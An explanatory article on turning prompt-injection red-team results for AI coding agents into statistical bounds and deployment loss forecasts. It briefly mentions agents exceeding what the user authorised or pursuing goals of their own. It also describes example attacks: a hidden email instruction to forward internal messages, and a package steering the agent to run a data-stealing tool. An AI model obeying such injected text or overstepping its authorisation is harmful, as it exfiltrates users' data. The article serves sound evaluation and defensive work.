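# Estimating losses from AI agents at deployment scale from breach tests

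## The problem, the terms and a test with no breaches

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating a web browser. Before a developer releases an agent, testers put it through a limited number of trials and count the breaches. A trial is one run of the agent in a test, and a breach is a harmful action that meets a definition the testers fixed beforehand. Estimating losses at deployment scale means using that count to forecast how many breaches to expect, and what they will cost, once customers run the agent millions of times. Insurers and reliability engineers do similar arithmetic for house fires and pump failures. It is harder for agents, mostly because the failures that matter are rare and people cause some of them deliberately.

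Such a forecast is hard to make from a test with no breaches, like the one in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's rival product, Codex. Three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) each went through 720 trials in Claude Code's auto mode, and no attack succeeded. In auto mode, software rather than the user vets the agent's work. It scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

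### How the test worked

All the attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model). An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

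Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each model. Anthropic did not see the scenarios, so its engineers could not tune the safeguards to them. A trial counted as a breach if the agent took an action that would have been irreversible and potentially harmful to the user outside a test. Anthropic gives theft of sensitive data, financial fraud and credential phishing as examples. The tests used the software that the two companies offered the public on 17 July 2026. In some tasks the agent received its results as text, and in others it had to use a browser from screenshots.

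Two design choices affect how widely the result applies. The attacks' designers had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the reported set, so every model in the comparison faced attacks made for a different one. This is a reasonable way to compare products, but it is a poor imitation of an attacker who wants to break into Opus 5 in particular and practises on it. Trajectory Labs also built its own browser integration, a thin layer over standard Chrome functions, and used it for both products. The test therefore excluded the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, which is why Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model and not every protection a real deployment might have.

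In the comparison runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suffered breaches in 5.83% of trials under Codex's automatic review mode, which works out at 42 of 720, and in 19.03% with full access and no review, so the attacks could do harm. Against Anthropic's latest models, the average breach rate was only 0.09% even with auto mode off and no additional safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two breaches in 2,160 trials. A fall from two breaches to none is far too small to credit to auto mode, and the absence of breaches may be due more to the models than to the checks around them.

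Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, thought auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the zero result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A third-party software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the tool that fetches them is a malicious program that steals data. Anthropic describes the 72 scenarios only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them resembles this attack.

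### From a count to a loss

What can an operator who will run the agent a million times a month infer from 720 clean trials? The simplest method multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = exposure × breach probability × mean severity

Exposure is the number of deployment events in which a breach of the tested kind could occur. The breach probability, p, is the chance that one such event ends in a breach. Severity is the loss caused by one breach. Expected loss is the probability-weighted average of the possible losses over a period.

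As an invented example, suppose a fleet of agents completes one million runs a month, and one run in a thousand is a hostile encounter, in which the agent meets an attack. Exposure is then 1,000 hostile encounters a month. If p, the probability of a breach per hostile encounter, is also one in a thousand, the expected number of breaches is one a month. If a breach costs $2,000 on average, the expected loss is $2,000 a month.

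Each factor is hard to estimate, though multiplying them is trivial. Exposure has to be in the same units as the test. All 720 trials contained an attack, so the test gives a breach rate per hostile encounter. An operator of the invented fleet who multiplied that rate by all one million runs would forecast losses of $2 million a month, a thousand times too much. Operators usually know how many runs they have but have only a vague idea how many were hostile. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions one engineer, Martin Emde, who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. That is more than three times the number of trials per model, but it doesn't show how many of those sessions touched a file or web page with an attack in it.

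The breach probability depends on more than the agent, because it is an average over particular attacks, tasks and software settings. In a different test of auto mode, Anthropic ran 110 browser scenarios ten times each in Claude Cowork, another of its agent products. Fable 5 had one breach in 1,100 trials, and the other three models had none. That breach happened after a safety filter had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8. The rate for "Fable 5 in auto mode" therefore depends partly on how often a different model answers in its place.

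It also covers only prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three other reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager and exceed what the user authorised, it may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, or it may pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the safeguards on 52 real overeager actions, the safeguards let 17% through. That percentage is the chance that the safeguards miss a dangerous action the agent has already attempted. To get p for the formula, an operator would also need to know how often agents attempt one.

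Mean severity is the factor most likely to mislead, because it reduces a wide range of harm to one number. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code. The invented fleet's mean of $2,000 could describe a thousand breaches that cost $2,000 each, or 999 breaches at $100 and one at $1.9 million. A company might survive the first pattern but not the second. The factors can also be correlated. If attackers concentrate on agents that handle payments, hostile encounters are more common where breaches cost the most, and multiplying three separate averages gives too low an estimate.

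### The statistical terms

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying $50 has an expected value of 50 cents, although no ticket pays that amount. The fleet's expected loss of $2,000 a month is likewise a long-run average. In many months the fleet will lose nothing, and in some it will lose several times that amount.

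Trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every trial has the same breach probability and none affects another, as with throws of one die. Asking one person the same question ten times does not give ten independent opinions. Similarly, 72 scenarios run ten times each may be closer to 72 independent trials than to 720.

For a fixed number of i.i.d. trials, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count of breaches. With n trials, the probability of exactly k breaches is

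P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are the breaches. Take ten trials and a breach probability of 10%. The chance of no breach is 0.9^10, or 35%, the chance of exactly one is 39%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A tester would see a clean record about a third of the time from an agent that fails one run in ten.

For a count of zero, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n. If a test has 720 trials, like the real one, and p is the fleet's invented one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no breaches is 0.999^720, or 49%. An agent that would cause the fleet one breach a month, on average, therefore has an almost even chance of completing such a test without a breach.

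The Poisson distribution serves when opportunities are very many and each is very unlikely to end in a breach, as in deployment. It needs only the expected number of breaches in the period, written λ (lambda):

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. For the invented fleet, λ is 1 a month. If breaches occur independently, 37% of months will have none, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more, so an operator learns little from a first month without a breach.

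Confidence describes how often a procedure works. A 95% upper bound on p, the usual choice, comes from a procedure whose answer falls below the true breach probability in at most 5% of tests. If 200 testers (an invented number) each tested an agent and computed such a bound, on average no more than ten would get a bound that was too low, and those testers could not tell this from their own data. A 95% chance that one particular agent's p lies under its bound is a different claim, which requires some assumption about p from before the test. For 720 trials with no breaches, the 95% upper bound is about 0.4% if the trials are i.i.d.

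### Four gaps between test and deployment

Scale, dependence, retries and adaptation each separate a record like this one from a forecast.

The most obvious gap is in scale. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that evaluations may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. An attack technique can fail thousands of times and still work within the first million attempts. Suppose p were one in 100,000, another invented figure. A test of 720 i.i.d. trials would have no breaches more than 99% of the time, but a million hostile encounters would produce ten breaches on average.

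Dependence means that trials can share a cause. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, the breach rate was 0.54%, or about 15 breaches in 2,800 trials, all in one scenario. The rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the overall rate describes none of the 14. Breaches collected by red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can mislead in a similar way. A larger number of breaches may be the same attack repeated, according to Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. In deployment, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can cause a thousand breaches at about the same time.

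A count per trial also leaves out persistence. Real attackers can run a campaign, a series of attempts towards one goal, and may need only one success. Anthropic put the chance of a breach of Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, using a set of attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had assembled from public competitions. By September the set had nine more scenarios and several hundred more attacks, and the test set-up had changed somewhat. Anthropic then reported 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model.

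Adaptation is the widest of the four gaps on the published numbers. An adaptive attacker studies the system and changes the attack in response, whereas the attacks in the 720 trials came from work on an older model. Anthropic reports a test in which Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker against Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios, the second with longer training on more varied attacks. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no scanning for injected instructions, the breach rate rose from 2.68% with the first version to 90.93% with the second. With scanning, it rose from 0.39% to 18.21%. Both versions had trained on the scenarios used to score them, an advantage that real attackers seldom have, and neither was tested against the full auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the researcher Rehberger described an attack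 on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs. He described it on 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result of no breaches.

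## Bounding the probability of a breach per trial

The upper bound of about 0.4% for 720 trials without a breach is valid only if, before seeing any results, the testers decided what counts as a breach, what counts as one trial, and when to stop testing.

### Choices to make before counting

A measured breach rate can depend heavily on how a breach is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse) on three small open models. One kind succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant only that the reply contained no stock phrase of refusal, but in 2.7% when an AI grader also had to find the reply specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 did not answer the request at all.

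Testers can justify a strict or a loose definition of a breach, but they have to choose before they see the results. Suppose an agent's true breach probability is 0.5%, an invented figure. It will get through 720 trials without a breach 2.7% of the time, and the testers will compute a bound that is too low only in those cases. If they would dismiss a single breach as harmless and narrow the definition to exclude it, they will report a clean test whenever the real count is zero or one, which happens 12.5% of the time. For an agent whose breach probability is just above the bound from a clean test, the bound can then be too low 20% of the time instead of at most 5%.

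AI developers who report zeros also count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares tests in which they reported zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's figure comes from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Google's Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the number of attempts varies from 5 to 30. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula for independent trials. A result given only as "0%" is even harder to use because it may have been rounded. For example, three breaches in 720 trials is 0.42%, which rounds to 0%. In this section, n is the number of runs, and every calculation assumes that the runs are i.i.d., though ten runs of one scenario may not be.

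When to stop a test is the easiest choice to get wrong, because continuing looks diligent. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, insist that the count of clean runs must restart from zero after a failure, and after any change to the software unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. They point out that 10,000 clean hours are much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten fixes, even though neither record ends with a known fault. But restarting also gives a team repeated chances to pass by luck. If the fixes achieve nothing and the breach probability stays at 0.5% per trial, a team that allows itself ten attempts at 720 trials has a 24% chance of eventually getting a clean series. Readers therefore need to know about every series, including the abandoned ones.

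Extending a test has a similar effect. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control programs trained by trial and error, suggests adding trials only while early results leave certification feasible. This is harmless if testers use the early results only to give up, but being able to declare success at several points raises the chance of wrongly approving an agent. To show with 95% confidence that a breach probability is below 0.5%, a tester needs 598 trials with no breaches, 947 with one, or 1,258 with two. Each of these plans, if fixed in advance, approves an agent with a breach probability of exactly 0.5% no more than 5% of the time. A tester who starts with the first plan and extends the test to the next whenever the agent fails approves that agent 9.4% of the time by the third look. Testers can avoid this increase by scheduling the looks beforehand and dividing the 5% among them.

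### The zero-breach bound and the rule of three

The chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 720, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is 0.415%, or about one breach in 241 trials. An agent with a higher breach probability would complete all 720 trials without a breach less than 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't show where p lies below the bound. An agent that breaches in one trial in 300 and an agent that never breaches could both produce this result.

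A shortcut avoids the root. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 0.417% for 720 trials, which is cautious because it is slightly above the exact bound. It is still tolerable at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

The rule became well known through medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave it its usual form in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance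 that makes tissue show up on a scan) that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times the old one's, so the clean record is no reason to switch.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues stress that a small series has a high bound because it contains too few operations to rule out a high risk, not because the operation is more dangerous. A high bound can be misread in drug safety too. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule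 of three to assign frequency categories to some side effects seen only after a drug goes on sale, and the review of drug-safety methods warns that this can make those side effects look more common than they are.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the bound to eight public sets of harmful prompts. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set in the review, it is 0.14%. Seven of the eight sets are large enough that a model that fails one time in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of completing the set without a failure. None is large enough to meet that standard for a model that fails one time in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 prompts.

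### When there are some breaches

The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 extends the same reasoning to any count. After k breaches in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer breaches would occur 5% of the time:

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.05

Each term is a binomial probability with n trials. When k is zero, only the first term remains, which gives the equation above. Otherwise no simple formula gives p, but a spreadsheet can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution (a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In Excel the formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

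For the Codex run with automatic review (42 breaches in 720 trials, or 5.83%), the 95% upper bound is 7.48%. Dividing the 5% error equally between an upper and a lower limit gives an interval from 4.24% to 7.80%. The lower limit is about ten times the upper bound for a Claude model with no breaches, and chance can't explain that gap if the trials are i.i.d. The interval applies only to the version tested. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of the automatic review shortly before the results came out, and that the new version could change the results.

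Many statistical packages report a two-sided interval by default. For 720 clean trials, the upper end of that interval is 0.511%, compared with 0.415% for a one-sided bound, because the two-sided interval assigns half of the permitted error to a lower limit that is zero anyway. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly uses a one-sided bound in this case. Reports should state which kind they use, since the difference is larger than most of the refinements people argue about.

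One breach in the 720 trials would have raised the bound from 0.42% to 0.66%, and two would have raised it to 0.87%. In the separate browser test, Fable 5 had one breach in 1,100 trials, which gives a bound of 0.43%. Although one breach sounds worse than none, this bound is almost as low as the one from 720 trials without a breach.

Most textbooks give a different interval from Clopper and Pearson's, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no breaches, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if p were known to be zero. The interval is also unreliable for small counts above zero. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when p is 0.5%, it contains the true value 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

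Brown and colleagues also criticize the Clopper-Pearson interval, calling it "wastefully conservative" because it often contains the true value more than 95% of the time and is therefore wider than necessary. They recommend other intervals for everyday use. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that practitioners keep using Clopper-Pearson because its coverage never drops below the stated level. It seems the better choice for a release decision, since an interval that is somewhat too wide requires extra trials, while one that is too narrow can lead to the release of agents that the test should have stopped.

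### Bayesian estimates

Calculating an expected loss requires a single best estimate of p. The observed rate, zero, is too low, and the upper bound, 0.415%, is deliberately high. The Bayesian approach gives a value in between. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about p before the test, and updates it with the results.

The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k breaches in n trials, the updated distribution, or posterior, is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Its mean is

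(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like a record of earlier testing, with a breaches in a + b trials. The uniform prior sets a and b to 1, which makes every value of p equally likely before testing. After 720 clean trials, the posterior mean is 1/722, or 0.139%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, sets both to 0.5, and its posterior mean is 0.5/721, or 0.069%. The 95th percentile is 0.415% with the uniform prior and 0.266% with the Jeffreys prior.

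The two priors would give nearly the same estimate for the Codex run, where 42 breaches lead to posterior means of 5.96% and 5.89%. When there are no breaches, the one breach or half a breach that the prior adds is the whole numerator, so the estimate doubles or halves depending on the choice of prior, which the data cannot inform. Winkler and colleagues show that an analyst can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to zero by choosing an even smaller value of a. They also object that both priors put half of their probability on values of p above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a medical dye (or a commercial agent).

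They recommend a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they suppose a prior mean of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022%. The 95th percentile is 0.11%, compared with an upper bound of 1.8% from the rule of three. Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one.

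A developer may be tempted to base the prior on the previous model's record. Even people who agree on the prior mean may disagree about the answer. For example, two hypothetical priors might both have a mean of one breach in 1,000 trials, but one carries the weight of 100 earlier trials and the other the weight of 1,000. After 720 clean trials, the first gives an estimate of 0.012% and the second 0.058%. The second estimate is almost five times as high because the clean record moves a firmer prior less. No test of this size can settle which prior is right, so an honest report gives the results under several priors and says where each came from.

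Winkler and colleagues still prefer this to putting a cautious bound into every calculation, because of the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. Using the rule of three's upper bound for that rate put the chance at about 2%, while using a posterior mean, from a prior based on medical advice, put it at about 5%. The cautious bound therefore made a dangerous condition look less likely. Bounds suit decisions about whether to release an agent, but the full posterior is safer for averages and for calculations with several steps.

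### Missed breaches and false alarms

So far n clean trials has meant n trials that were really clean. In practice a person or, increasingly, another AI model grades each trial and may overlook a breach. If the grader misses a fraction f of breaches, it reports them at a rate of only p × (1 − f). A test with no reported breaches bounds that lower rate, and dividing by 1 − f gives the bound on p:

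p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − f))

Anthropic's announcement gives no error rate for the grading of the 720 trials. If the graders missed a hypothetical 20% of breaches, the bound would rise from 0.42% to 0.52%. If they missed half, it would double to 0.83%.

Graders can be much worse than that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI grader for agents handling customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper warns against treating this as the share of individual failures caught. If a grader did miss 80% of individual breaches, 720 clean trials would give a bound of about 2.1%. The paper's main conclusion is that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked how much the grader misses.

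To estimate f, testers need a set of breaches that people identified without the grader's help. The 42 breaches in the Codex run can't be used if the same grader found them, because it caught all of them by definition. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers give the grader 50 known breaches and it catches 40. The best estimate of f is then 20%, with a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 34%. To combine the two uncertainties, testers can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, as *agent-risk* (2026) does with a pair of limits that must hold together. The bound on reported breaches is then 0.511% and the grader catches at least 66% of breaches, so dividing the first by the second gives a combined bound of 0.77%. Fifty examples are too few to support the 0.52% from the simple correction.

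False alarms push the count the other way. If s is the share of real breaches that the grader flags (1 − f in the notation above) and c is the share of harmless trials that it correctly passes, then

reported rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this relationship and solves it for p:

p = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

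Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader of the Codex run missed 20% of breaches and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless trials. The estimated breach rate would rise from 5.83% to 6.1%, or about 44 real breaches. The 42 trials the grader flagged would then consist of 35 real breaches and seven false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, the formula would give a negative answer, meaning that false alarms alone could explain all 42.

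A count of zero breaches needs no correction for false alarms, which can only raise a count. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about seven of 720 harmless trials and would almost always flag at least one. A reported zero therefore suggests that either the grader seldom flags anything or people reviewed the flags and discarded the false alarms. Such a review doesn't recover missed breaches, because nobody looks again at the trials that weren't flagged.

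*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction for nonzero counts becomes unstable when its denominator, s + c − 1, is small, which happens when the grader is poor at telling breaches from harmless trials. With invented values of s = 30% and c = 80%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in p. Testers who reuse one set of grader error rates for several agents also assume that the grader errs equally often on all of them. That assumption may be wrong if a new model describes its actions more persuasively than the old one did.

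Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If testers run an attack 100 times and count it as successful when the grader flags any run, a false-alarm rate of 1% per run produces at least one false success 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response out of many, not just of single verdicts.

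### Bounding several things at once

Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models, and each has its own 95% bound of 0.415%. Someone who wants all three bounds to hold together has less than 95% confidence, because each has its own chance of being too low. The chance that at least one fails could be as high as 15%. Dividing the 5% by the number of bounds, m, removes the problem:

p = 1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n)

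This works however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For three models, the bound becomes 0.57%. It would be 0.73% for ten bounds at once and 1.05% for 100. Because the bound grows so slowly, testers have little reason to leave the correction out. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same correction in a harder setting, where agents repeatedly change themselves and test each change on the same benchmark.

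If the graders checked all 720 trials for data theft, fraud and phishing and found none, the 0.415% bound applies to each type as well as to all three combined, because no single type can be more likely than a breach of any type. The bounds are looser if each trial could end in only one type. Suppose, for illustration, that 240 trials tested each type. The bound for each type alone is then 1.24%. For all three bounds to hold together, each rises to 1.69%, about four times the 0.415% bound. An operator who cares mainly about fraud needs to know how many trials gave the agent an opportunity to commit it.

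The correction for multiple comparisons must count every bound the testers computed, including those they left out of the report. For example, if a company tests ten products and publishes only the one clean result, it must correct for ten comparisons.

### How many clean trials a bound requires

At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the equation and the rule of three becomes a rule of 4.6, which requires about 54% more trials. Engineers have used these multiples for years. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, that requires 300 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 460 at 99%, for the lowest safety level. The next level requires 3,000 or 4,600. On the count alone, 720 clean trials would meet the lowest level but fall far short of the next. Daniels and Tudor think such figures are misleading for most software,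 because the chance of failure changes with the program's state and surroundings.

The table assumes i.i.d. trials, perfect grading and a single bound. The row for 72 trials shows how much the result would weaken if each scenario in the Trajectory Labs test counted only once.

| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.17% | 4.08% | 6.20% |
| 300 | 1.00% | 0.994% | 1.52% |
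| 720 | 0.417% | 0.415% | 0.638% |
| 1,000 | 0.300% | 0.299% | 0.459% |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.0998% | 0.153% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0300% | 0.0460% |
| 100,000 | 0.00300% | 0.00300% | 0.00461% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000300% | 0.000300% | 0.000461% |

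## Checking whether trials and safeguards fail independently

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, giving 720 trials per model. All ten runs of a scenario use the same task and hidden instruction, so an agent that resists the attack once will probably resist it again. The 95% upper bound on the breach probability is 0.415% if a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and 4.1% if repeats add no information.

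### The two ends of the range

Suppose each scenario has its own breach probability, and let p be the average over all the scenarios the testers might have written. At one extreme, every scenario has breach probability p. The 720 runs are then i.i.d., the chance of no breaches is (1 − p)^720, and the bound is 0.415%, as before.

At the other extreme, a share p of scenarios always end in a breach and the rest never do. One run reveals which kind a scenario is, and the other nine only repeat the answer. The test amounts to 72 trials:

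(1 − p)^72 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 4.08%

No other mixture of scenarios gives a higher bound. A scenario picked at random has a clean first run with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all ten of its runs are clean can't exceed 1 − p. The chance that all 72 scenarios are clean therefore can't exceed (1 − p)^72, which is less than 5% if p is above 4.08%. This holds for any mixture, however the ten runs of a scenario relate to one another.

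The bound is at least 0.415% for any mixture of scenarios, as long as the ten runs don't affect each other. The curve (1 − x)^10 bends upwards, so its average over scenarios with different values of x is at least (1 − p)^10, where p is the average of x. Differences between scenarios can therefore only make a clean record more likely and raise the bound.

The lower figure, 0.415%, still holds for the average over these 72 scenarios, however much they differ, because the product of 72 unequal chances of a clean run is never larger than it would be if all 72 equalled their average. But an operator has to generalise to scenarios that nobody tested, which requires the higher figure, 4.1%. Even that may be too low, because it treats the 72 scenarios as independent draws from everything attackers might try, although one company wrote them all.

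The right bound depends largely on how often the weak scenarios fail. In the July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5, the only scenario with any breaches failed in about 7.5% of attempts. If all weak scenarios failed at that rate and the others never did, 72 clean scenarios would give a bound of 0.56%. Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs. If weak scenarios failed that often, the bound would be 2.4%. Ten runs will usually expose a weakness that fails so often if the test includes the scenario, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from scenarios missing from the test.

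### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the information lost to repetition with the design effect. Let v be the variance of one run, m the number of runs per scenario, and r the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The variance of the sum of m runs is m × v from the single runs plus m × (m − 1) × r × v from the pairs, or

m × v × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when the runs are uncorrelated and m when they are identical. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective number of trials:

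effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

With ten runs per scenario and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 720 trials are equivalent to about 131 independent trials, and the bound rises to 2.3%.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.77 | 7.9 | 91 | 3.2% |
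| 1 | 10.0 | 72 | 4.1% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents, at least for task success. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The correlation between runs of the same question was 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions and 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The newer model had the higher correlation at every difficulty level. If that trend continues, repeated runs will become less informative as agents become more consistent.

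Breaches are much rarer than failed tasks and may be correlated to a different degree. When a few weak scenarios account for all the breaches, r is roughly the breach rate in those scenarios. In the Opus 5 test with 14 scenarios, r comes to about 0.07. Even this small correlation had a large effect because each scenario had 200 attempts. The design effect was about 15, so the 2,800 attempts were worth about 190 independent ones.

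*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls the effective number of trials a heuristic, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing zero breaches. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the breach probability varies between scenarios according to a beta distribution. With r = 0.5, that model gives a bound of 1.4% for the 72 clean scenarios. If the weak scenarios fail about half the time and the rest never fail, the bound is 2.1%, the highest that any mixture with r = 0.5 can produce. The heuristic's 2.3% is therefore slightly cautious. The 1.4% and 2.1% bounds differ only because they assume different mixture shapes, so r alone doesn't determine the bound.

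Correlated responses also reduce the effective sample size in other areas of AI testing. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set held about as much information as 407 independent answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, treating the responses as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

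### What a clean record can't reveal

To estimate r, testers compare how much results vary between scenarios with how much they vary between runs of the same scenario. When every result is zero, there is no variation of either kind, and the formula for r divides zero by zero. This leaves r undefined, which is easy to misread as a low correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) faced this problem in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* when they measured whether defences against jailbreaks fail together. They chose a weakly protected model as their main target because, with a stronger model, some defences hardly ever failed and the correlation was undefined.

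A record without breaches is, if anything, weak evidence that breaches cluster in particular scenarios. Suppose two hypothetical agents each have an average breach probability of one in a thousand. The first has that probability in every scenario, so it has a 49% chance of completing the 720 trials without a breach. The second always fails in one scenario out of a thousand and never in the others, which gives it a 93% chance. The Trajectory Labs test would rarely catch the second agent, although both would cause the same average number of breaches in deployment.

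The comparison runs help partly, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did suffer breaches in the same scenarios. Anthropic reports 42 breaches in 720 runs for Codex with automatic review, and separates text tasks from browser tasks, but doesn't give a count for each scenario. If 42 scenarios had one breach each, r would be about zero. If four scenarios failed in all ten runs and a fifth failed twice, r would be about 0.96. Breach counts for each of the 72 scenarios would be enough to calculate r for that model, but applying it to the Claude models would still be a guess, because they may have different weaknesses.

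Pooling the results for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 leaves the worst-case bound on their average breach probability at 4.1%. The three models had 2,160 trials in total, but all were tested in the same 72 scenarios.

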